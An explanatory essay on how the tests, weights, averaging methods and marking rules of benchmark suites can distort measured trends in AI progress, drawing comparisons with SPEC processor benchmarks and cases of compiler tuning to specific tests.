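# How the Choice of Benchmark Suite Shapes Measured Trends in AI Progress

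## What does it mean to read a trend from a benchmark suite?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a set of tasks, a method of marking the answers, and a score for comparing systems. Research groups and companies often run several benchmarks together as a benchmark suite and combine the results into one score. They then plot the best combined scores against the systems' release dates. The slope of the resulting line is the usual evidence for claims about how fast AI is improving.

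Such a line can fall while the systems get better. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, publishes an Intelligence Index, which it describes as a metric for "tracking AI progress" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In August 2025 the top score was 68, for OpenAI's GPT-5 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis*, 2025). On 24 July 2026 it was 61, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a far stronger model (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 5*, 2026). The tests had changed in between. Only four of the eight benchmarks behind the 68 were still in the suite behind the 61, where they carried 32% of the weight.

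Claude Opus 5's score then changed with the tests and grading too. It rose to 63 in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) started using new AI models to grade some of the answers and updated one of the tests. By late November, its score was 44 on a largely new set of tests (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5*).

### The terms

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In their example, MNIST, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image, and the metric is the share of images that a program identifies correctly. Language models are also usually scored by the share of tasks they do correctly. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

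A suite also needs a rule for combining scores. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average,

I = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is the score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight, the share of the total that it supplies. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine benchmarks in version 5.0.1. FrontierCode 2.0, a test of changes to open-source code, has a weight of 15%. AutomationBench-AA, in which models carry out office workflows in simulated business software, has 5%. A ten-point gain on FrontierCode therefore adds 1.5 points to the index, and a ten-point gain on AutomationBench adds half a point.

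A frozen suite keeps the same tests, weights and grading over the period compared. The Intelligence Index was frozen between mid-June and early August 2026, so the scores of 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June and 61 for Claude Opus 5 in July were measured the same way. In an updated suite, the maker changes the tests, weights or grading but continues the series under the same name. The Intelligence Index has had more than a dozen versions since January 2024, so over its full history it is an updated suite.

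Makers of benchmark suites often update them because of saturation, which happens when the best systems score so near the top that a test no longer separates them. Current methods read about 99.87% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of how well models follow instructions, in June 2026 because it no longer separated the leading models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

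Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on web pages that include a mathematics exam and its solutions may be recalling the answers when it is tested on that exam. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore make independence between the evaluation data and the model their first condition for treating a score as an estimate of performance on new cases. Keeping questions private reduces the risk. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs AutomationBench on a private set of 657 tasks.

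Linking means placing scores from different suites on one scale, using tests or systems the suites share. Epoch AI links 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using models evaluated on more than one benchmark to work out which benchmarks are harder.

### Three uses of a suite

People use a suite to rank the systems available today, to measure how much a system has improved on an earlier one, or to estimate a rate of growth and any change in that rate. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general problem as M(F) ∧ A → I, which means that measurements M of a set of models F support an inference I only when combined with some assumptions A. Ranking systems requires the fewest assumptions, and estimating a rate of growth requires the most.

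Someone choosing a model this week needs only to know how the models rank, and there is fairly good evidence that benchmarks can show this. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes an experiment with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Researchers built a second dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data and made it as unlike ImageNet as they could in everything except size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although accuracy figures generally do not carry over even between similar datasets. For more recent systems, Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. The median was still 0.68 between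 benchmarks from different fields.

By contrast, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even benchmarks meant to test similar skills. To address this, they propose giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. This conflict in the evidence probably depends partly on which models are compared. A test that easily separates a 2023 model from a 2026 model may still not reliably order two models released in the same month.

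To measure how much a system has improved, a benchmark must use the same scale each time, as well as rank systems correctly. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from scientists' requests to AI agents, shows that judges can agree on rankings but differ on scores. Three AI models judged 1,602 runs by nine models. Their rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.955 out of 1, but their scores differed by a full point on the overall average and by 1.47 points on scientific accuracy. Two of the judges found that two models reached an average of 8, the mark for a defined standard of work, and the third found that none did. If one of these judges had scored last year's model and another had scored this year's, the change in score would have combined the model's improvement with the difference in the judges' severity.

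The August 2026 update of the Intelligence Index moved most models by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points without any change to the model. A shift of that size matters a good deal when the top three models are within two points of one another, as they were that July, but hardly affects comparisons between models a generation apart.

For a rate of growth, a point must also mean the same amount of improvement wherever it falls on the scale. Suppose that four systems, released a year apart, all take three suites:

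| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly gains | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 20, 20, 20 | steady |
| Suite B | 5 | 15 | 40 | 80 | 10, 25, 40 | speeding up |
| Suite C | 40 | 65 | 77 | 80 | 25, 12, 3 | slowing down |

The three suites rank the systems identically, and that ranking may be correct, but their scores show three different trends. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores preserves the ranking but can turn steady growth into an acceleration or a slowdown, so checking the ranking can't reveal an error in the trend.

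*The Price of Intelligence*, a 2026 study that builds a price index for AI services, reports two checks of its capability scale. Newer models score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.880 between capability and release date across 757 models, and the scale has a correlation of 0.930 with Epoch's index across 504 models. The study treats these as its least informative results because almost any competent measure would pass. That seems right, and it applies equally to other indices whose makers cite a high correlation with an existing index as proof that theirs work. Two indices can have a correlation of 0.93 in how they rank models and still give different answers about whether progress has doubled in speed.

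Epoch AI intends its index for this third use. It fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and cautions that the absolute value of a slope therefore means nothing. Epoch AI considers a change in the slope meaningful because a ten-point step should in theory represent the same improvement at 100 as at 140. The reliability of that comparison depends on the statistical model, which places every system on a single scale of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, acknowledges that a single number cannot cleanly capture what AI models can do.

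Several groups, including forecasters, already rely on such lines. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a shorter companion to the paper, estimates that leading models gain about 0.6 units a year on the scale used at the time and projects that rate forward. Anthropic reports its own version of Epoch's index, with internal benchmarks added, in its models' system cards, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. Benchmark scores also matter to governments. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls the benchmark score "a governance instrument" and notes that companies cite it in regulatory filings. Economists need a measure of capability to tell whether AI has become cheaper or merely different, which *The Price of Intelligence* sets out to do.

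### The comparison with processors

The computer industry has argued over similar questions since the 1980s. In 1988 a handful of workstation vendors founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) because they wanted realistic standard tests. Its first processor suite, released in 1989, had ten programs and compared other machines with a VAX 11/780. *SPEC Discusses the History & Reasoning Behind SPEC95* (Reilly, 1995) presents that suite as a replacement for vague and confusing claims in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and MFLOPS (millions of floating-point operations per second). SPEC has since released six more generations, the latest in May 2026.

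SPEC CPU 2026 contains 52 benchmarks in four suites. Most come from real applications, such as the GCC compiler and a model of regional ocean currents. The tester runs each program, the tools check that the output is correct, and the result is a time in seconds. A program's score is the reference machine's time divided by the tested machine's time. In an example from SPEC, the reference machine, a Lenovo server with a chip from 2019, needed 37,556 seconds for a program that plays Othello. A machine that finishes in 2,956 seconds scores 12.70. The score for a whole suite is the geometric mean of these ratios, which is the nth root of the product of all n ratios.

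With this way of averaging, the choice of reference machine doesn't affect the ratio between two machines' scores, so nobody can use that choice to favour a product. Suppose machine A takes aᵢ seconds on program i, machine B takes bᵢ seconds, and the reference machine takes rᵢ seconds. A's score divided by B's is then the geometric mean of (rᵢ/aᵢ) ÷ (rᵢ/bᵢ). The reference times cancel, leaving the geometric mean of bᵢ/aᵢ.

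SPEC is a useful comparison for AI because it has spent nearly four decades freezing and replacing benchmark suites, works by written rules and publishes its results. Its processor committee includes direct competitors such as AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia. In *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites*, the committee's chair, Silber-Chaussumier, calls the work "always a catch-up game" because nobody can develop benchmarks ahead of the hardware. Processor buyers face a puzzle similar to the one with the Intelligence Index. An unchanged machine normally scores lower on the 2026 suite than on the 2017 one because the new reference machine is faster, and SPEC offers no formula for converting one score into the other.

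The comparison has a serious limit, though, because AI capability has no natural unit. A processor's speed on a program can be measured in seconds, so a machine that finishes in half the time is twice as fast on that program, regardless of who chose it. (Which programs belong in the average is a separate question that measuring in seconds doesn't resolve.) But a model that answers 80% of the questions in a test is not twice as able as one that answers 40%, because the gap between them depends on how many questions of middling difficulty the test's makers included.

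The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index includes AA-Briefcase, which gives models long office projects and rates them on an Elo scale, like the one used for chess players. To add these ratings to the index's weighted average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so a lead of 100 Elo points is worth 0.75 points on the index. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 1.5 points. The choice of divisor therefore affects comparisons between models, whereas SPEC's reference times cancel out in a comparison of two machines.

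The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the nearest thing AI has to a natural unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points was associated with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. However, two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ widely in how hard they are for a model.

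## How can the choice of tests change the measured rate of progress while the systems stay the same?

A model's score on a test depends on the model's ability and the test's difficulty. A response curve describes how the two combine, and the most common one is

score = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)),

where e is a constant of about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. A model one unit above the test's difficulty scores 73%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Near 50%, an extra tenth of a unit of ability adds about 2.5 points. Near 98%, it adds less than 0.2. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies this kind of curve to AI because benchmark scores tend to follow a rough S shape over time and as developers use more computing power.

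Suppose the best system's ability rises by one unit a year, from 0 in year 1 to 4 in year 5, and three groups measure it. One group uses an easy suite, of difficulty 0, for all five years. Another uses a hard suite, of difficulty 4, throughout. The third starts with the easy suite and replaces it in year 3 with one of difficulty 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Yearly changes | Apparent trend |
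|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | steady |
| Frozen easy suite | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 23, 15, 7, 3 | slowing down |
| Frozen hard suite | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 3, 7, 15, 23 | speeding up |
| Updated suite | 50% | 73% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 23, −46, 23, 23 | collapse, then recovery |

In year 5, someone who saw only the easy suite would conclude that progress had almost stopped, while someone who saw only the hard suite would conclude that it had never been faster. The score on the updated suite fell from 73% to 27% only because the tests changed. The year 2 system would have scored 12% on the new tests, so performance on those tests rose from 12% to 27%.

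If the response curve is right, a formula can undo the distortion in a frozen suite. The natural logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score) equals ability minus difficulty, so the easy suite's scores convert back to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. But the conversion is unreliable near the top of the scale. On a 100-question test, an increase from 98 to 99 correct answers converts to 0.7 units of ability, which is more than eight months of progress in this example, while an increase from 50 to 51 converts to about two weeks.

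Scores on real tests also depart from the simple curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that faulty questions can keep the highest possible score below 100%, and that a model guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%. If 2% of the easy suite's questions have wrong answer keys, a flawless model scores 98%, and the formula gives it an ability of about 4 however capable it is.

Large differences in ability can disappear at the bottom of a benchmark's scale. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 is much better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also warns that its method of linking benchmarks probably overstates the difficulty of the newest ones, because most models' scores on them lie on the flat part of the curve.

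### The mix of difficulties and the weights

Most suites contain tests of varying difficulty. In the next table, ability rises at the same steady rate, and only the mix of tests or their weights change.

| Suite | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests at difficulty 2 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 15, 23, 23, 15 |
| One test at each of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 19% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 14, 17, 17, 14 |
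| Half the tests at −1, half at 5 | 37% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 63% | 8, 5, 5, 8 |
| Tests at 0 and 4, weights 80% and 20% | 40% | 59% | 73% | 82% | 89% | 19, 14, 9, 7 |
| Tests at 0 and 4, weights 50% and 50% | 26% | 39% | 50% | 61% | 74% | 13, 11, 11, 13 |
| Tests at 0 and 4, weights 20% and 80% | 11% | 18% | 27% | 41% | 60% | 7, 9, 14, 19 |

Gains in ability look largest at the difficulties where tests cluster. With every test at difficulty 2, a year of progress in the middle of the period adds 23 points, compared with 17 when the tests are spread evenly. Gains look smaller where there is a gap in difficulty. The suite with tests only at −1 and 5 shows slower progress in the middle years, when systems have mastered most of the easy material but can still do little of the hard material.

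The same thing happens among the questions inside a single test. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, each benchmark has a slope that multiplies (ability − difficulty) and reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The examples above use a slope of 1. If the tasks were so alike that the slope was 3, a test of difficulty 2 would give scores of 0%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 100%. The score would rise 90 points between years 2 and 4, even though ability grew no faster in those years than in the others.

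To separate this year's leading models well, a benchmark needs many questions near their level. Having so many questions at that level also makes the next small improvement look large.

Changing the weights has the same effect as changing the mix of difficulties, because doubling a test's weight in an ordinary average is the same as including it twice. The last three rows of the table apply different weights to the same two tests and systems. Giving most of the weight to the easy test makes measured progress slow down, and giving it to the hard test makes measured progress speed up. Equal weights give a nearly straight line here only because the two difficulties are symmetric around the middle of the period. With tests at difficulties 0 and 1, equal weights would also produce a slowdown.

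A test's scale can also act as a hidden weight, as the divisor for AA-Briefcase does. SPEC gives an example in which a system scores 1 on one test and 100 on another, and both tests have equal weight. Improving the first score by 10% raises the average by 0.1%, while improving the second by 10% raises it by about 10%. Percentages limit this problem because they all run from 0 to 100, but they don't remove it. If every recent model scores between 94% and 96% on a test, that test has little influence on the trend, whatever its official weight.

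### Questions chosen because models failed them

To make a hard benchmark, developers sometimes try candidate questions on existing models and keep only the ones the models get wrong. Chance alone can then produce an apparent improvement.

Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 questions on any run. A developer runs it once and keeps only the 50 or so questions it failed. The model scored 0% on those questions in that run, but it will score about 50% on a rerun, although it hasn't changed. The score rises because the model had failed those questions through bad luck rather than lack of ability.

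The size of the effect depends on how much luck affects the answers. If the model has a 90% chance on half of the 100 questions and a 10% chance on the other half, the developer will keep about five of the easier questions and 45 of the harder ones. The expected score on a rerun is then 18%. Requiring three failures before keeping a question lowers that score to about 10%, because almost none of the easier questions survive. This requirement doesn't help in the original example, where the model has an even chance on every question. Fewer questions remain after each run, but the model should still solve about half of them the next time.

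The developer can easily avoid the false gain by rerunning the old model on the finished benchmark and using that score as the baseline, instead of the zero from the selection run. A developer who selects new questions at every update needs to do this each time.

A second effect remains even when luck plays no part. Selecting questions by failure defines difficulty as whatever one generation of models could not do. Suppose models A and B each reliably solve 60 of the 100 questions, including 36 that both solve. If a developer keeps only the 40 questions that A fails, B will solve 24 of them, so A will score 0% and B 60% on every rerun. If B is released a year after A, the new benchmark will measure a 60-point gain between two models that scored the same on the original questions.

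The leap may still contain some information, since B can answer 24 questions that A can't. But the benchmark leaves out the 24 questions that A solves and B fails, so it counts differences in only one direction. The same bias affects successive models from one company. When the questions reflect a shared weakness, such as trouble reading diagrams, a single fix can let a model answer many of them and make a narrow improvement look general.

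### The dispute over averages

The same results on the same tests can lead to different conclusions, depending on how they are averaged. Computer engineers have argued about this since the mid-1980s. The standard example compares two machines on two programs.

| | Machine A's time | Machine B's time | B's time ÷ A's | A's time ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 10 | 0.1 |
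| Program 2 | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 0.1 | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean | 500.5 seconds | 55 seconds | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| Geometric mean | 31.6 seconds | 31.6 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| Total time | 1,001 seconds | 110 seconds | | |

Machine B takes on average 5.05 times as long as machine A when the tester divides by A's times. Dividing by B's times instead gives the same average for A, so the choice of reference determines which machine appears about five times slower.

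Fleming and Wallace (1986) concluded in *How not to lie with statistics* that the arithmetic mean leads to mistakes when results are ratios to a reference machine, and that the geometric mean avoids them. For example, if a machine's ratios to the reference machine on two tests are 10 and 0.1, their geometric mean is 1, so the two machines tie.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Smith argued that the real measure of a computer is the time it takes to do a given amount of work. Machine B finishes both programs in 110 seconds, while A needs 1,001, so B is 9.1 times faster. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement that works through the same example, calculates that the two machines would take equal time, as the geometric mean implies, only for someone who ran program 1 a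 hundred times as often as program 2.

Smith also showed that switching between the two methods can move a system from last place to first. In an example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper, three processors run two programs that make up 60% and 40% of the work. Processor Y has the longest weighted average time, 38 compared with 28 and 32 for the other two, but the lowest, and so best, weighted geometric mean, 23.0 compared with 26.4 and 30.3.

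In Smith's most useful example for trends, a computer's speed on one program stays at 1 million operations a second while its speed on another rises from 1 million to 1,000 million. If both programs contain the same number of operations, the same change in speed raises the arithmetic mean about 500-fold and the geometric mean 32-fold. The harmonic mean, which equals total operations divided by total time, only doubles, and it cannot rise further because the slow program still takes as long as before.

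The argument lasted partly because the two sides had different users in mind. John Mashey, one of SPEC's founders, proposed a settlement in *War of the Benchmark Means* (2004). Under his proposal, users who know which programs they run and how often should add up the times, weighted by use, as Smith recommends. Other users have only a suite that serves as a sample of the many programs people might run, and they want to know how much faster one machine tends to be on a typical program. For them, Mashey favoured the geometric mean, along with a measure of how widely the results vary. Mashey (2005) described the split as one between algebraic and statistical approaches, and found that some textbooks still contradicted one another.

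The statistical argument for the geometric mean assumes that the logarithms of the speed ratios follow a bell curve. Iqbal and John (2010), in *Confusion by All Means*, checked this against manufacturers' published results for SPEC CPU2006. On the integer programs, only 526 of 2,125 machines fitted the assumption by one standard test, compared with 362 when the ratios were not converted to logarithms. A single program, libquantum, which compilers could split across several processor cores, accounted for most of the misfit. The ten highest-scoring machines all ran it more than 600 times as fast as the reference machine. When Iqbal and John removed it, more than 97% of the machines fitted the assumption.

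A geometric mean reduces the effect of such an outlier but does not eliminate it. If a machine runs 11 programs 30 times as fast as the reference and a twelfth 600 times as fast, its geometric mean is 38.5, which is 28% higher than if all 12 ratios were 30. The arithmetic mean would be 77.5. Iqbal and John recommend reporting the spread of the results and treating outliers separately. In CPU 2026, SPEC publishes the ratio for each program as well as the overall score. Mashey wrote in January 1996 that SPEC had always insisted on publishing all the numbers because nobody could be sure how much of a user's workload any one program represented. He told people who compared SPEC scores to three significant digits that they "ought to think of these things as ranges".

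AI benchmarks have the same problem with outliers. *Emerging trends* (Church and Alonso, 2024) describes a talk in which Mashey examined SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. Three models scored 90.3 to 90.6 overall and people scored 89.8, so machines appeared to have overtaken people. But people were still ahead on four of the eight tasks, and the overall result depended on one outlier, the low human score on a reading task called MultiRC. Without that task, people average 93.1 and the best of the three models, ERNIE 3.0, averages 92.7. The date on which machines passed people on SuperGLUE therefore depends on whether the suite includes MultiRC.

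Church and Alonso suggest dividing each AI score by the human score and taking the geometric mean of the ratios. This would address a fault in SuperGLUE, which averages accuracy with measures in different units. However, the method suits processors better than AI. A processor's speed is the inverse of its time, so a geometric mean gives the same comparison whether the tester averages speeds or times. Success and failure rates on a test aren't inverses of each other. Suppose one model scores 50% and 98% on two tests, and another scores 60% and 90%. The second has the higher geometric mean of successes (73% against 70%), but the first has the lower geometric mean of failures (10% against 20%). Which model ranks higher therefore depends on whether the tester averages successes or failures, and the geometric mean was meant to prevent this sort of contradiction.

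Measuring yearly gains as ratios instead of points can also turn an acceleration into a slowdown. On the hard suite in the five-year example, the yearly gains grow from 3 to 23 points, but the score rises 2.6-fold in the first year and only 1.9-fold in the last.

Both of Mashey's methods are hard to apply to AI. Weighting results by use requires knowing a model's full workload, and few people know that for a general-purpose model. The statistical alternative requires the tests to resemble a sample of real tasks, but tests chosen because current models fail them aren't such a sample, and neither average corrects for that selection. Publishing the score on every test at least lets readers see whether a trend depends on one of them.

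### Pass or fail

The rule for marking a single answer can also change the shape of a trend. Many AI tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose a task has ten steps, the chance of getting each step right follows the easy suite in the five-year example, and errors occur independently. The chance of completing the task is the chance for one step raised to the tenth power:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
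|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step correct | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| All ten steps correct | 0.1% | 4% | 28% | 62% | 83% |
| All thirty steps correct | 0% | 0% | 2% | 23% | 58% |

The single-step scores show progress slowing down. With ten steps, the largest gain comes between years 3 and 4. With thirty steps, the models seem to have no ability for two years and then suddenly acquire it.

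This arithmetic was central to a debate about "emergent" abilities, which are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Wei and colleagues reported many examples in 2022. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric explained much of the suddenness. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim, that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" while linear or continuous ones show smooth, predictable change. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with continuous measures, most of the jumps disappeared.

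Later work has found jumps that persist after the change of metric. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at successive stages of training on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is based on the squared error in the model's probabilities. All three began to improve abruptly once the model's training loss, its error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks where jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It also objects that a smoother measure may reward wrong answers that resemble the right one.

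Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The training sums had lengths up to 35, and the test sums had length 40. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of successes and one of failures, even when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

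They found a similar split in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last layers and retraining it 80 times with some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. One group of the retrained models scored near 0%, and the other scored at least the 25% that guessing would give. A model three times the size consistently scored at least 25%.

In most studies of scale, researchers train one model at each size. According to Zhao and colleagues, such a study can record a jump because a successful run follows an unsuccessful one, even if the chance of success has risen only a little. The jump in that model's ability is real, but it doesn't show that progress in general has sped up.

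*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents sudden emergence as contested, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once. Pass/fail marking affects a trend however that dispute is resolved, because the effect follows from multiplying probabilities. Such marking is still useful for some purposes. Someone who needs a program that runs gets little from one that is 95% correct, so for that person the late surge in completed tasks is the progress that matters. But the surge doesn't by itself show a sudden change in the underlying ability.

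Analysts can detect most of these distortions from question-level results or by rerunning an old model:

| Mechanism | Effect on a frozen suite | Effect on an updated suite | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ends of the response curve | Progress looks too slow near the top and too slow near the bottom, with a surge between | A harder set of tests causes a false drop, and an easier set a false leap | Scores lie close to 0% or 100%, or the break coincides with a change of tests |
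| Difficulty mix | Gains look large where questions bunch and small where there is a gap | New questions close to the current models' level make the next gains look large | A surge comes mostly from questions of similar difficulty |
| Weighting | The trend takes the shape of the most heavily weighted tests | A change of weights raises or lowers scores at once | Other reasonable weights change the trend, or an unchanged model's score moves |
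| Selection by failure: chance | The first retest shows a false gain if the baseline is the selection run | The false gain can recur at every update | The old model scores well above zero on a rerun |
| Selection by failure: lasting effect | The models used for selection look too weak beside others | Each new generation's lead over the last looks too large | The gap shrinks when developers select questions with a different model |
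| Choice of average | One outlier can exaggerate growth or hide it | Adding or removing an outlier can bend the trend | The trend changes when the analyst leaves out one test or uses another average |
| Pass/fail marking | Early gains are invisible and later ones look sudden | A move to longer tasks brings a new flat period and another surge | Partial credit rises well before the pass rate does |

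## What happens to measured progress when developers know the test?

The distortions described so far can arise even if developers ignore the tests. But developers usually know which tests will be used to judge their products, and good scores help them sell. Tuning to the test means raising a score through work specific to the test, with little or no gain elsewhere. The clearest examples come from processors, because SPEC's tests are ordinary programs whose code processor makers can read, and SPEC publishes the result for each program.

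### matrix300

One of the ten programs in SPEC's 1989 suite, matrix300, only multiplied matrices, which are tables of numbers. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, it spent 99% of its time on a single line of code. Speeding up that line would therefore speed up almost the whole program.

To multiply two 300-by-300 matrices, a program calculates 90,000 entries, each the sum of 300 products. At eight bytes per number, one matrix takes up 720,000 bytes. The IBM Powerstation 550, a 1991 workstation, had only 64 kilobytes of data cache, the small, fast memory beside the processor. A simple program works through a whole matrix before it returns to the numbers it started with. By then the cache no longer holds them, so the processor has to fetch them again from the much slower main memory.

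A compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions, can avoid most of this waiting through blocking. It rearranges the loops so that the program works on small squares of each matrix. Three 50-by-50 blocks, one from each input and one from the result, take up 60,000 bytes and fit in the cache together. The program can then use each number about 50 times before fetching the next block, so it does the same multiplications but goes to main memory far less often.

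On the Powerstation 550, an enhanced compiler that used blocking made matrix300 more than nine times faster. The compiler also sped up nasa7, which, like matrix300, consisted of small mathematical routines, but it had essentially no effect on the other eight programs. The machine now ran matrix300 at 729.8 times the speed of SPEC's reference machine, while its ratios on the other programs ranged from just over 30 to just over 140. SPEC had chosen matrix300 to exercise the memory system, which the new compiler largely bypassed.

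The gain was absent a year earlier. A 1990 SPEC report for a slower IBM model, reproduced in *SPECmarks for RS/6000 systems*, shows a ratio of 17.2 on matrix300, compared with 14.5 on the gcc compiler and 42.8 on a chemistry program.

SPEC's overall score was the geometric mean of the ten ratios, so the ninefold gain on one program from the compiler change alone raised the score by about 25% (the tenth root of 9 is about 1.25). It raised the separate score for the six floating-point programs, which do arithmetic with decimal fractions, by about 44%. The gain in total running time is much smaller, because matrix300 took up only 6.7% of the suite's time on the reference machine. For a machine with equal ratios on all ten programs, making matrix300 nine times faster would raise overall speed by only about 6%.

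SPEC replaced the suite in January 1992. According to Case's *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, SPEC dropped matrix300, expanded the suite from 10 programs to 20, and moved all input data into separate files. The data for matrix300 had been written into the program, so an aggressive compiler could do much of the calculation before the timed run began. Dixit writes in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* that SPEC's members also voted against a combined score for integer and floating-point programs.

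Both suites used the same reference machine, so Dixit's tables of results show how scores changed for the same computers:

| Computer | Floating-point score, 1989 suite | Floating-point score, 1992 suite | Change | Change in integer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 6000/560 | 143.6 | 85.5 | −40% | −4% |
| HP 9000/750 | 116.1 | 75.0 | −35% | −14% |
| SGI Crimson | 77.8 | 61.5 | −21% | −4% |
| Sun SPARCstation 2 | 27.4 | 22.7 | −17% | 0% |

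The IBM machine's floating-point lead over the Sun fell from 5.2 times to 3.8 times. SPEC had removed matrix300 but also added nine floating-point programs, so the removal does not explain the whole drop. But the integer scores changed much less, which suggests that the old floating-point programs had inflated some machines' scores far more than others'.

### Intel's compiler and the 2017 suite

A similar dispute arose more than 30 years later over xalancbmk, a program in SPEC's 2017 suite that converts XML documents into web pages. In February 2024, SPEC added a notice to results obtained with certain versions of Intel's compiler. In the notice, quoted in Club386's *Intel is accused of cheating its CPU performance but not by AMD*, SPEC wrote that the compiler improved performance on xalancbmk by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". SPEC objected that the resulting transformation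 had "narrow applicability".

Compilers sped up matrix300 with a general technique that happened to suit it extremely well. For xalancbmk, SPEC complained that Intel's compiler relied on advance knowledge of the program and its data. Such a compiler can produce correct results, but buyers may learn little from its score about how fast other programs will run.

Counts of the affected results rose as reporters looked further. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported well over 2,000. The next day, the site's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* put the number above 2,500, and TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* later gave more than 2,600. SPEC kept these results for historical reference but stopped publishing new ones that used the optimisation.

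SPEC's rules allow an optimisation only if it improves performance and produces correct code for a class of programs larger than a single SPEC benchmark or suite. A compiler maker may therefore study the xalancbmk benchmark, find a weakness in the compiler and fix it, as long as the fix also speeds up other programs.

Tuning a compiler for one program raises a suite's score less when the suite averages more programs. SPEC's 2017 integer suites have ten programs each. If a compiler made one of them, xalancbmk, 50% faster and changed nothing else, the overall score would rise by about 4%. That is small compared with a decade of progress in processors, but it could change which of two competing chips scores higher.

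### Base scores, peak scores and disclosure

SPEC limits tuning partly by publishing two kinds of score. The tester may choose different compiler settings for each program for a peak score, but must use the same settings for all programs in a given language for a base score. The gap between the two gives buyers some idea of how much a machine's speed depends on expert tuning. Tech Monitor reported that SPEC introduced a rule for the 1992 suite that allowed manufacturers to publish peak scores only if they also showed base scores.

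The enhanced compiler on the Powerstation 550 used special settings for matrix300 and nasa7 that it did not use for the other eight programs. A base rule, which requires the same settings for every program, would have prohibited this. But it cannot stop a compiler from automatically recognising a test program and giving it special treatment under those same settings.

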